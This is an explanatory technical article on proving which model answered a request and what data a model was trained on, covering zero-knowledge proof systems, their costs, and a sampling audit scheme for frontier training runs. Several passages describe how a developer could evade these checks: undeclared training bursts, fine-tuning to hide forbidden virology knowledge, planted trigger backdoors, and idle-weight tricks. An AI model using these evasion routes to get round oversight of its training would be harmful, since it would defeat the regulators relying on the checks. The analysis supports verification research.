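FlashProve also proves less computation per token than its 400 billion parameters suggest. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Each token therefore uses about 17 billion parameters, and the prover only has to handle those. A conventional model with 400 billion parameters would use all of them for every token, about 23 times as many.

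The prover also needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory in addition to the GPU's own 80 GB. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, longer than the roughly nine seconds the H100 takes to make it. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of the release as "intermediate progress". A FlashProve proof identifies the model that produced an answer but doesn't establish anything about the model's training data.

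The overhead of 72 to 94 times does not apply to training, partly because FlashProve relies on fixed weights. Before answering any requests, the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the model, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A developer who trains all the weights changes them at every step and has to commit again each time.

How much the commitments add to proving time depends on the batch size. For a small batch of 64 sequences with 2,048 tokens each (131,072 tokens), proving the forward pass at 110 tokens per second takes about 20 minutes. Committing to the weights and Adam's two running averages takes almost two hours, assuming each average takes as long as the weights. For a batch of 16 million tokens, which is closer to the scale of frontier training, proving the forward pass alone takes about 40 hours of GPU time, so the commitments add only about 5%.

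For large batches, the bigger uncertainties are in the backward pass and numerical precision. In full training, the backward pass adds two matrix products for each one in the forward pass. Training also needs higher precision than inference so that small weight updates aren't lost to rounding. No published test has measured how a system as fast as FlashProve would perform with those requirements.

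### What a frontier run would cost

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing for a 90-day pre-training run. If proving every step takes 1,000 times as much computing as training, at the same hourly price, the proof would cost $100 billion and take about 246 years on the developer's original cluster.

Some sources attribute a much higher estimate, roughly 500,000 times, to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The study's summary does not include this figure, and it is unclear which model, proof system or hardware the estimate assumes. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are not among the six verification methods that Baker and colleagues recommend developing, which include chip security features, devices that monitor chips from outside, and whistleblower programmes.

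The calculations below show how much the result depends on the choice of multiplier. None of the multipliers comes from a proof of pre-training, so the results are not forecasts.

| Overhead | Where the multiplier comes from | Cost of the proof | Time on the original cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94× | FlashProve's inference test at the heaviest load | $9.4 billion | 23 years |
| 137× | VeriLoRA's timings for the 3-billion-parameter model | $13.7 billion | 34 years |
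| 1,000× | The usual round figure for a LoRA step | $100 billion | 246 years |
| 11,100× | The highest overhead Xia, Xu and Wang measured | $1.1 trillion | 2,700 years |
| 500,000× | The estimate credited to Baker and colleagues | $50 trillion | 123,000 years |

A proof would cost about as much as a very large data centre in the top row of the table, and around two fifths of the world's annual economic output in the bottom row. Even the lowest cost is 94 times the price of the model, and no developer is likely to pay that much for a proof.

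A pre-training step could have a higher overhead than a LoRA step because the prover has to handle gradients for every weight, commit to all the weights again after each update, and usually prove Adam instead of plain gradient descent.

Larger models could also have a lower overhead, because some of the proving work grows more slowly than the training work. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, while the sumcheck proof takes work proportional to n². If n rises from 4,096 to 16,384, the multiplication takes 64 times as long but the sumcheck takes only 16 times as long, so the overhead for this part of the proof falls to a quarter. The attention scores and non-linear functions do not benefit in the same way, and the prover still has to compute the matrix product exactly.

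It is also unclear whether the proof would run on the developer's existing hardware. A frontier developer's GPUs are optimised for low-precision matrix products, and a cluster designed for proving could be much cheaper per proof. It could also cost more if the witness needs far more memory than these GPUs have.

### What better engineering and hardware could save

VeriLoRA's proving time is split among several steps, which limits the speedup from improving any one of them. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, opening commitments takes 26.1% of the time, so reducing that to zero would speed up the whole proof by a factor of only 1.35. If lookups took 39% of the time, the top of the measured range, reducing both to zero would speed it up by a factor of about 2.9.

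Reusing work on the frozen weights has similar limits. In principle, the prover could merge the openings from many steps, since they all refer to the same commitment. This could save up to 30% of the proving time with 64 tokens, but less than 5% with 2,048, because opening the weights takes 11.5 seconds in both cases while the rest of the proof takes much longer with 2,048.

Training in integers could speed up witness generation. The prover currently repeats the computation in field arithmetic. If training used integers that could be used directly in the proof, the tensor cores could produce most of the witness as they trained the model. This could save at most 19% of the proving time for the LoRA steps in the table, and up to 44% for zkLLM's longer input.

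Xia, Xu and Wang made four ordinary software changes to zkLLM that seemed likely to make it faster, but together they cut the total time only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Keeping the prover running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping data on the GPU instead of writing it to disk saved 1.3. A different algorithm for the elliptic-curve sums added 1.3 seconds, and generating the witness in integers added 2.2. On another server, the change to integers appeared to save time, so the result depends on the machine as well as the software.

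Switching proof systems gave a clearer gain. In a test on one block of a language model, replacing elliptic-curve commitments with hash-based ones cut proving time by about a third and verification time by about 60%, but the proof grew about sevenfold, to more than 6 MB. The hash-based version also used a much smaller field, which may explain some of the speedup.

Reported speedups from specialised hardware are often much larger, but they mostly apply to individual parts of a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reviews Chimera, a GPU system that made sumcheck about eight times as fast. The whole proof became only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast, because commitments then took up most of the time. A design for FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task, made commitments up to 264 times as fast as software on a processor, but the complete proof only 3.85 times as fast.

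Most of this hardware also targets other kinds of proofs. Of the 20 designs in the review, only three have reported tests on machine-learning models or circuits, and all three used convolutional networks rather than language models. None focuses on lookup arguments, which took up to 39% of VeriLoRA's time. A custom chip might also be out of date before it ships, because proof systems have changed quickly in recent years.

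Making better use of existing AI hardware looks more promising. TensorZKP breaks field arithmetic into small matrix products that tensor cores can handle. Its developers report that it is 36 times as fast as an ordinary GPU prover, though on generic computations rather than neural networks.

Some of these savings could weaken security. In the zkLLM code that Xia, Xu and Wang modified, the proof did not check the values of the weights, so someone could change the weights and still pass verification. They describe this as a limitation of the code. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes an attack that works even if the proof is sound. A provider chooses weights that make most of a large model do nothing, then truthfully proves that it ran a model of the advertised size.

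If TensorZKP's full gain applied to training, an overhead of 1,000 times would fall to about 28 times, and proving the $100 million run would cost $2.8 billion. Getting the overhead below 10% would require cutting it by another factor of about 280, so proposals that aim for an overhead of a few percent prove only a sample of the training steps.

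## Proving properties of the trained model instead of the run

A developer can avoid proving any training steps by proving something about the finished model. In a full proof of training, the weights must satisfy W = P(D, s), and the prover must work through every step of P. Proofs about the finished model need less computation because they replace this equation with a condition that the prover checks once, such as "these weights have a loss below 2.5 on this text". The proving time doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model.

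But the regulator no longer learns how the developer arrived at the weights. How much this matters depends on how many other weights would meet the same condition. For simple models such as logistic regression, the condition can be so strict that only weights very close to the right ones meet it, but the known conditions for language models are also met by models trained on very different data.

### Distance from the best possible model

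Logistic regression has a convex loss, so a plot of the loss against the weights is bowl-shaped. With a small addition described below, the bowl has a single lowest point, w*. This point depends only on the data and the loss, not on the seed or the order of the examples. Tan and colleagues therefore have the developer prove that the finished weights w lie within a small distance of w*, a property they call optimum vicinity.

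Nobody knows w* exactly, but the gradient at w limits how far away it can be. Suppose the loss L is m-strongly convex, which means that it curves upward at least as fast as a parabola with second derivative m. Then for any two points u and v,

L(v) ≥ L(u) + ∇L(u)·(v − u) + (m/2)·‖v − u‖²

where ∇L(u) is the gradient at u and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Write this once with u = w and v = w*, write it again with the two swapped, and add the results. The loss values cancel, and the gradient at w* is zero, which leaves

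∇L(w)·(w − w*) ≥ m·‖w − w*‖².

The left side is at most ‖∇L(w)‖·‖w − w*‖, so

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / m.

The value of m is usually unknown and can depend on w*. But developers often add a regularization term, (λ/2)·‖w‖², to discourage large weights, and this makes any convex loss at least λ-strongly convex. The developer can therefore divide by λ, which is public, instead of m, and get a looser but still valid bound.

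In the one-weight model, the example x = 1, y = 0 has a loss of w². With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 1.25w², which is lowest at w = 0. At w = 0.1, the gradient is 0.25. Dividing it by the true m of 2.5 gives the exact distance to the minimum, 0.1, while dividing by λ gives a bound of 0.5. The developer can tighten the bound by training for longer, which brings the gradient closer to zero.

The prover has to compute the gradient only once, over the whole committed dataset. The prover represents each number by a lower and an upper bound, so rounding can make the proved distance too large but never too small.

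Tan and colleagues tested this on five datasets with between 30,000 and just over a million records, and proved distances of 0.0073 to 0.0084. The proofs took between 13 minutes and 4.9 hours and required one side to send the other up to 203 GB of data. Tan and colleagues estimate that Garg and colleagues' protocol would need about 145 hours to prove 1,000 passes through a dataset similar to the one that took 4.9 hours. The two protocols use different proof systems, so this is only a rough comparison.

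They also compared the number of operations in the new proof with the number in a proof of all 1,000 passes. The new proof was up to 246 times smaller when written as operations on single bits, but at most 4.6 times smaller when written as multiplications of whole numbers. The second saving is probably lower because tracking the limits takes many comparisons, which are awkward to express as multiplications. Both savings grow with the number of passes.

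A small distance also limits how far the developer can manipulate predictions. For logistic regression, a model within distance d of w* gives a probability that differs from the optimal model's by at most 0.25·‖x‖·d, where x is the input. With 44 features of about 1 each, ‖x‖ is about 6.6, so a distance of 0.01 can change the probability by at most about 0.017.

The table gives the share of predictions that at least one of 1,000 alternative models reversed, as a range across the five datasets. The first row is the seed experiment described earlier. "Confident" again means a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55.

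| Alternative models | Confident predictions reversed | Other predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, different seeds | 1.5–13.5% | 43–49% |
| Within 0.1 of the optimum | 0.4–3.1% | 89–99.8% |
| Within 0.05 | 0–0.3% | 51–70% |
| Within 0.01 | 0% | 10–16% |

The models in the last three rows were random points within the given distance. A cheat would move the weights in the direction that most affects the target prediction, so the table understates the danger. The formula covers this case and shows that, at a distance of 0.01, the prediction would change by less than 0.05 for most records. The change could be larger for records with unusually large values.

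For these models, the proof also supports the claim that the developer used only D. If a lender adds thousands of records from outside D, the minimum of the training loss moves, and the gradient computed on D alone is no longer close to zero there. The lender can then prove only that its model is within a large distance of the one that minimizes the loss on D, unless the extra records barely changed the model. The regulator doesn't learn how many steps the lender took or where training started, but the proved distance holds regardless of either.

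### Why deep networks fall outside the bound

The bound fails for deep networks because their losses are not convex. For example, a network with two weights in sequence predicts w₂·w₁·x, so its squared-error loss on the data point x = 1, y = 1 is (w₁·w₂ − 1)². The loss and its gradient are both zero wherever w₁·w₂ = 1, so there is a curve of best models instead of one. The gradient is also zero at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the network always predicts 0 and the loss is 1. A small gradient therefore doesn't show that the weights are near any particular model, or even that the model is good.

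In a large network, models with equally low loss on D can behave very differently on other inputs. One might have a hidden trigger that the developer planted by training on documents outside D. Tan and colleagues list some networks that other researchers have rewritten as convex problems, including two-layer ReLU networks, but they tested only two simple classifiers, logistic regression and support vector machines.

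*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different condition for deep networks. It relies on evidence that models perform better on new data if small changes to their weights barely increase the loss. The prover starts from the finished model and takes a short series of steps on batches chosen by a public seed. Each step pushes the weights towards higher loss before updating them. The prover then proves how much the model's sensitivity to these pushes fluctuated across the steps. Low fluctuation suggests that the model learned general patterns instead of memorizing its data.

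For VGG-11, this proof took 89 minutes. The paper estimates that proving 150 passes over the training data step by step would take 118,671 hours, or about 80,000 times as long. That estimate is consistent with Kaizen's 15 minutes per step.

The proof shows only that the developer calculated the fluctuation correctly. The evidence linking low fluctuation to good performance on new data comes from experiments, where the measure flagged overfitted models and models with planted triggers that test accuracy had missed. The paper acknowledges that there may be no such measure that can detect every trigger, because some triggers have no statistical connection to the training set. A model trained on D and the forbidden virology papers could also score well, since learning more virology need not make it less stable on D.

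### A test chosen after the weights are fixed

*zkLLMPoT* applies the idea to language models by proving the result of a test.

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the loss on the next token, and the range of acceptable results.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor sends the test text.
4. The developer runs the model on the text and proves the result.

The order prevents the developer from training the model on the test. But the developer sees the text in step 3 and could train its next model on it, so the auditor needs new text for each model.

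On an A100 GPU with 512 tokens of text, zkLLMPoT's reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The paper compares these proving times with the 882 seconds that Kaizen needs for one training step on a much smaller network. But Kaizen also proves the backward pass and the update, while zkLLMPoT proves only a forward pass, so it is closer to a proof of inference.

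The researchers got these times by timing the main operations separately and adding up the results, rather than by timing a complete proof. They used matrices of the right size filled with artificial numbers. For the non-linear functions, they estimated some times from measurements at other sizes.

The totals also leave out the commitments. Committing to the weights took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. At the reported 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, a 13-billion-parameter model would take about half an hour. The developer can reuse this commitment in later tests, but has to commit to new activations each time. Longer texts would be much slower to prove. Softmax already takes 56% to 64% of the time for the smaller models, and the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length of the text.

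Despite its name, zkLLMPoT proves nothing about the training data or the loss used in training. In the one-weight model, training on either x = 1, y = 0 or x = 2, y = 1.5 leads to a weight of 0.8. If developer A trains on the first example and developer B on the second, their models are identical, so no test can distinguish them. If the auditor picks x = 3, y = 2, both developers can prove a loss of (2.4 − 2)² = 0.16.

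Two language models trained on different data would normally have different weights, but both could pass the same test. Suppose developer A trains a model on dataset D, and developer B trains one on D and dangerous virology papers. The auditor picks a passage about chemistry and accepts any loss below 2.5. If A's model has a loss of 2.31 and B's has a loss of 2.30, both developers get a valid certificate.

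The auditor could test the models on virology text instead, where an unusually low loss would be suspicious. But B can anticipate this test and, before committing to the weights, could fine-tune the model to give such text a low probability while leaving much of the knowledge in place. The auditor would also miss a planted trigger unless the test happened to contain it. *zkLLMPoT* warns against treating a certificate as a guarantee of where a model came from or whether it is safe.

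The certificate is more useful for claims about performance. In published results the paper cites, further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A developer could prove such an improvement without revealing the weights, and the auditor would know the developer hadn't swapped in a different model for the test.

### Questions about the committed data

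To answer questions about the training data, the developer needs to prove that the model was trained on that data. ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit et al.) does this by proving every training step. This doesn't reduce the work of the initial proof, but the developer can then answer each new question without proving the training again.

The developer commits to each training example separately, and a public source of random numbers sets the order of training. When an auditor later asks for a function of the data and the weights, the developer computes the answer and proves that the computation used the same data and weights as the training proof.

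For a copyright check, F converts each training image into a list of numbers that describes its content, and compares it with the list for the copyright holder's image. Changing one pixel barely affects these numbers, so the check is harder to evade than a search for exact copies. The check cost $108 in cloud computing for a set of 1,020 flower photographs, or about 10.6 cents per image. At that price, checking a million images would cost about $106,000.

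Other questions need only a sample of the data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular film by estimating the film's rank. An estimate accurate to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while one accurate to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Finding out how the recommender would have behaved with different inputs cost $8,456, because the developer had to train it twice and prove both runs.

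A developer could save most of this money by skipping the training proof and answering questions only about the committed data. But it could then commit to a clean dataset that it never used. Even with a zkLLMPoT certificate, the regulator would know that the dataset was clean and that the model performed well, but would have no evidence that the model was trained on that dataset.

Even with the training proof, ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned training data. Answers to an auditor's questions also disclose information, and enough narrow questions could reveal the whole dataset. The developer therefore needs the right to refuse some questions, and the developer and auditor have to agree on which ones.

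### Proofs of differentially private training

Some proofs establish that no single record had much influence on the model. Differential privacy makes this precise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives a model in O] + δ.

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%, plus the small allowance δ.

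The usual method is DP-SGD, which changes ordinary gradient descent in two ways. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which uses trusted hardware instead of zero-knowledge proofs to certify the training, gives the formulas. The training program first clips each example's gradient g_i to a maximum length C:

ḡ_i = g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖).

It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise z from a bell curve with standard deviation σ·C, and divides by the number of examples in the batch. Suppose C and σ are both 1 and a batch of two examples has gradients of 4 and −0.5. Clipping turns them into 1 and −0.5, which sum to 0.5. If the noise is 0.3, the program updates the weight with a gradient of (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4.

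The noise added to protect training records makes the model less accurate, so a developer has a reason to leave it out. An auditor can attack the model to test whether it leaks records, but a failed attack doesn't show that a better one would fail too. Brave, a browser company that helped develop a proof system for this purpose, says Apple did not publish the exact privacy setting of a system it had deployed.

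Proving a DP-SGD step takes more work than proving an ordinary training step because clipping requires the length of each example's gradient. An ordinary proof can handle the gradient of the whole batch as one matrix product. For a network with 10 million weights and batches of 16, a straightforward DP-SGD prover would have to handle 160 million gradient values per step instead of 10 million.

The noise is also difficult to prove. A developer who chose the noise could set it to zero every time, and a regulator who knew it could subtract it and undo the protection. In one solution, the developer commits to secret random numbers and the regulator then supplies its own. The proof combines the two sets, so neither side controls the noise and only the developer knows it.

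*Confidential-DPproof*, the 2024 system that Brave describes, gives the developer a certificate for particular values of ε and δ. It took about 100 hours for a logistic regression model with 41,000 parameters, according to *zkLLMPoT*. The auditor has to stay online throughout and gets no proof to pass on, so a second regulator would have to repeat the process. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) attributes both the need for this live exchange and the large amount of data involved to the enormous number of operations in the proof.

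*VeriDP*, published in 2026, proves the gradients, clipping, averaging and noise at every training step, and uses recursion to keep the proof compact. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that VeriDP takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example to prove on one processor core, for networks with up to 11.2 million parameters, and identifies memory as the main limit. At that rate, proving one pass through 50,000 examples would take between 4.7 hours and 4.9 days. VeriDP is a proof of training with extra conditions, so the total proving time still grows with the number of steps.

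*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) uses a condition similar to optimum vicinity to avoid proving each training step. It divides training into phases. At the end of each phase, the developer proves that the gradient is small, which places the weights close to that phase's optimum, and then adds noise to the weights. Changing one record can move the optimum only a limited distance, so noise scaled to that distance hides the change. The number of proofs depends on the number of phases rather than steps. However, the argument works only if each phase has a single optimum that one record cannot move far.

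Differential privacy is of limited use for the developer's original claim because it limits the influence of single records, and the limit weakens for groups. If k records change together, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1, the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^250, which is too large to be a useful limit. Limiting the factor for all 250 documents to e would require an ε of 0.004, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

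## Proving a random sample of steps in the GPU's own arithmetic

A regulator could ask for proofs of only a few randomly chosen training steps if it accepts a good chance, rather than certainty, of catching a cheat. The developer records every step as it trains and proves only the ones the regulator picks afterwards. Balan and colleagues describe two older systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that work this way. For a small image classifier with batches of 128, VeriML took 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that itself took 1.5 seconds.

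In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed proving a random sample of the steps in frontier pre-training. They would prove the BF16 and FP32 calculations that the GPU did, instead of a fixed-point version of them. The proposal is a design, and most of its cost figures are estimates for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

### What the developer records during training

Before training, the developer publishes a single hash:

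h = H( H(specification) ‖ R(D) ‖ R(W_0) )

Here H is a hash function, R is a Merkle root, D is the dataset, W_0 is the starting weights, and ‖ joins strings end to end. The private specification lists every operation in a training step, with its number format and the order of its additions, and gives the rule for choosing batches.

The starting weights W_0 also stay private, so the developer could start from a model already trained on forbidden data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat a proof of where W_0 came from as a later upgrade, outside their main security analysis.

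The training has to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same bits. The developer can't store every intermediate value of a frontier run, so it publishes commitments and recomputes the values when the regulator asks for them. If one bit differs the second time, the hashes don't match and an honest developer fails the check.

At every step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six arrays in each layer: the layer's input and output, the three inputs to attention, and the attention output. For 2,048 tokens, that is about 35 GB to hash. The developer publishes the roots in a chain, where each link includes a hash of the one before. Meanwhile, the network taps hash the traffic between servers.

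The regulator commits to a random seed before training starts. After training, the regulator signs the last link of the chain and reveals the seed, which determines what the developer must prove. A developer who learned the seed earlier could avoid detection by cheating only in places the regulator wasn't going to check.

To answer a challenge, the developer needs the weights from the chosen step. One BF16 copy takes 810 GB, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 TB. Adam's two running averages, at four bytes per number, would add another 3.24 TB per step. Storing every step of a long run is impractical, so the developer would either save occasional checkpoints and replay the training from the nearest earlier one, or answer challenges on each stretch of the run before deleting it. A developer that can't reproduce a chosen step fails the audit, because otherwise it could avoid a check by claiming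 to have lost the data.

### Checking floating-point arithmetic

The proofs are generated in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which executes a program and proves that it did so correctly. Executing a whole training step in the zkVM would be far too slow, so the developer reruns the step on ordinary GPUs and passes the results to the zkVM, where a public checking program confirms that the values match the published Merkle roots and are consistent with the declared operations.

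Most of the work is checking multiply-adds, the basic operation of a matrix product. To check 1.5 · 1.25, for example, the proof starts from the BF16 values, which are stored as 192/128 and 160/128. It multiplies the integers, 192 · 160 = 30,720, and combines the scales to get 30,720/16,384 = 1.875. The product needs no rounding, because two 8-bit integers multiply to at most 16 bits and FP32 holds 24. Adding the product to the running total takes more equations, because the proof must align the two exponents, add, and check that the GPU rounded the result correctly.

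Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiply-add needs about 90 equations, or constraints, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. The estimate of 90 assumes standard rounding after every addition. GPUs differ in how they order additions, round, and handle very small numbers, so each type of chip needs its own set of equations, tested against the real hardware.

Activation functions are easier than in fixed point. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so a table of that size covers every input exactly.

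Matrix products need sampling because they involve so many multiply-adds. For 2,048 tokens, the matrix that computes attention queries in one layer of the 405B model produces 33.6 million outputs, each a sum of 16,384 products. Checking every output would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints. Sumcheck can't reduce this directly, because floating-point sums are rounded. The regulator therefore picks 4,605 outputs at random, and the proof recomputes only those, which takes about 6.8 × 10^9 constraints.

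The proof samples only 500 attention outputs because each one takes much more work to recompute. GPUs usually run attention as a single fused operation that never writes its intermediate scores to main memory, so the prover can commit only to the inputs and the output.

Proving the whole step with sampling takes an estimated 2.6 × 10^13 constraints. If each GPU handled a million constraints per second, a speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic, 1,024 GPUs would take about seven hours and cost around $14,000. They estimate that sampling reduces the work by a factor of about 82,000. But at their own figure of 90 constraints per multiply-add, checking every multiply-add in the step would take about 2.2 × 10^17 constraints, which makes the factor closer to 8,600.

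Training the 405B model on 2,048 tokens takes about 5 × 10^15 arithmetic operations, or a few seconds on one H100, but proving that step takes more than 7,000 GPU-hours. The overhead factor is therefore in the millions, compared with about 1,000 for VeriLoRA's fixed-point proofs, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The design is practical only if the regulator asks for proofs of very few complete steps.

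### The opening proof, the step proofs and the compute limit

The opening proof, or genesis proof, connects the private specification to a real computation. After the developer publishes h, the regulator picks random positions in the dataset. The developer runs one full training step on those examples, starting from W_0, and proves that the examples came from D and that the step followed the specification. With a small batch, the proof would cost about $1,000.

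The step proofs cover the rest of the run. The regulator's seed determines which step to check and whether to check one operation, one layer or the whole step. Neighbouring checks are linked because the committed output of one layer must be the committed input of the next, and the weights after a step must follow from the weights and gradients before it.

The proofs can also enforce a limit on total compute. The developer publishes the limit F_max before training, and each step proof carries a running total:

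F(t) = F(t − 1) + (operations in step t), with F(t) ≤ F_max.

If each step takes 4 × 10^19 operations and the limit is 10^25, the total reaches the limit at step 250,000, and the developer can't make a valid proof for step 250,001. The counter covers only declared work, so the regulator needs other checks for hidden work. It can check for a weight tree of the wrong shape, which a model wider than declared would have, and for extra network traffic, which extra training steps would produce. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

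### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose a fraction p of the items is false and the regulator checks k of them at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − p, and all k miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching the cheat is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 1% of the numbers in a matrix are false, the probability that all 4,605 checks miss them is 0.99^4,605, or about 8 × 10^−21. Meeting the target of 10^−20 takes only 4,583 checks; the higher number comes from a common approximation. The probability that all 4,605 checks miss rises to 1% if 0.1% of the numbers are false, and to 63% if 0.01% are false.

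These figures apply within a step that the regulator has already chosen. Choosing an altered step is much harder. Suppose the developer alters 1,000 steps out of 1,000,000, so that p is 0.001. If the regulator checks 100 random steps, the probability of catching an altered one is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. A 99% chance requires checking about 4,600 steps. At $14,000 each, those proofs would cost $64 million, for a model that cost $100 million to train, and would take about 80 days on 16,384 GPUs.

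A developer adding only a short burst of undeclared training can reduce the chance of detection much further. It could pause after step 500,000, train for 1,000 extra steps on the virology papers, and publish the result as the weights after step 500,001. Only one published step in a million would then be false. Checking 4,600 steps would have a 0.46% chance of finding it, and a 99% chance would require checking 990,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of catching a single bad step is only about the number of steps checked divided by the total, and describe the scheme as "detection-grade".

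The network record is then the main defence. Extra steps on the monitored servers would produce more messages than the declared steps account for. But the developer could run the burst in a data centre without taps, or inside a single server if the job is small enough. The regulator would then have to notice the new weights being copied back.

Sampling works better against cheating that goes on throughout the run. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the input data catch it with probability 1 − α^−Q. For a 99% chance of catching it, the regulator needs two checks if the developer used ten times the declared data, seven if it used twice as much, and 49 if it used 10% more.

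The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest model made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. For that fraction, the same formula requires about 2.9 million checks. Each check takes little compute to prove, but in a run of a million steps the checks would fall on about 94% of the steps, so the developer would have to keep or recompute the data for nearly the whole run.

### What the audit and the training overhead would cost

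For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a mixture of many small checks and a few large ones.

| What the proof covers | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of one | Number in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 s | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 min | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 min | $360 | 100 |
| A whole step | 7 h | $14,000 | 10 |

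The total is about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. If 0.1% of the steps are altered, ten whole-step proofs have only a 1% chance of including one of them. The smaller checks raise the chance only if they happen to test the part of the step that the developer changed.

The prices also assume a step of 2,048 tokens, while a frontier batch can contain 16 million. Each number in a weight gradient is a sum over every token in the batch, so checking one number for a batch that large takes about 1.4 billion constraints. Sampling 4,605 numbers from each of the seven weight matrices in all 126 layers would take about 225 times as many constraints as the whole-step estimate and cost roughly $3 million. The regulator could instead check the contribution of only 2,048 tokens, but the batch contains about 7,800 groups of that size, and a cheat might have altered only a few.

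The developer also pays for recording the run, whether or not the regulator asks for proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million.

Most of the overhead comes from making training deterministic. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s, this added 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Nobody has measured it at 405 billion parameters. The rest of the overhead is mainly hashing. The target for optimised hashing code is 0.5% to 1.5%, while the unoptimised version would add 1.6% to 3.3%.

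### Obstacles

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a proof of concept is about 36 months away, which would be mid-2029. They expect verification chips designed from scratch to take six to ten years.

Attention is the largest source of overhead, and that problem may already be close to solved. In the backward pass, each query's gradient is a sum of contributions from many positions in the text. *DASH* (2026) explains that different processors on the GPU compute these contributions and add them to a shared total as they finish. The order varies from run to run and, because of rounding, so does the total. Adding the contributions in a fixed order makes the total the same every time, but processors then have to wait for each other.

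*FoldAttention* (2026) avoids the wait by using a sum that comes out the same in any order. Training step times for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were within 0.5% of those with ordinary, nondeterministic attention, and three separate runs of 2,000 steps produced identical weights. The provers would still need equations that describe this way of adding, and the model was far smaller than frontier models.

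Tensor parallelism is harder. It splits each matrix among the GPUs in a server, which then add up their partial results in every layer. For large messages, the fast method on Nvidia's hardware isn't deterministic, and the deterministic settings lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this could make a step take 6% to 10% longer, although they expect the real effect to be small because the GPUs can communicate and compute at the same time. They propose writing custom code for this communication. The estimate of 2% to 10% excludes this overhead, even though frontier runs typically use tensor parallelism. The taps also miss this traffic, because it stays inside the server.

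The base design doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, where the developer would also have to commit to and prove the choice of subnetworks for each token. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples and the proof would have to show that the committed model produced them. These are large gaps for a scheme aimed at frontier developers, many of whom use both techniques.

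Chips make silent errors about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 of them. Such an error could make an honest developer fail a check, so a developer who falsified a step could blame the hardware.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the riskiest open problem to be proving backpropagation, the calculation of gradients in the backward pass. They write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it with a million parameters or more. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Kaizen and zkDL each proved training steps, including the backward pass, for networks with about 10 million parameters. Elsewhere in the proposal, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the problem more narrowly, as a proof for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. That version is consistent with the earlier work,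 since Kaizen and zkDL used integers in a finite field and neither proved a language model.

### Trust in the network record

The network record makes the scheme depend on hardware again, because the record is useful only if the developer can't tamper with the tap. The security analysis assumes that the tap's secret key is safe and does not cover a tap rigged to help the developer. Commercial taps exist, but developing an open, tamper-evident one that can hash 400 gigabits per second is another of the 13 open problems. The alternative is a network card that signs its own record, which requires trust in the card's vendor.

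Even an honest tap records only a stream of bytes. To use that record, the proof needs a rule for which bytes belong to which number in the model. Nvidia's communication library arranges the bytes differently depending on its settings, and its format isn't a stable public standard. Someone would have to keep the format constant, either in a modified version of the library or with Nvidia's help.

### Sumcheck with rounding errors

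A version of sumcheck that tolerated rounding could replace the entry-by-entry checks of matrix products. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such a shortcut would cut the largest part of the prover's work by a factor of 10 to 100. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano et al., 2025) develops a protocol that might eventually make this possible. Its verifier accepts each answer that is within a small tolerance δ of the expected value, instead of requiring equality.

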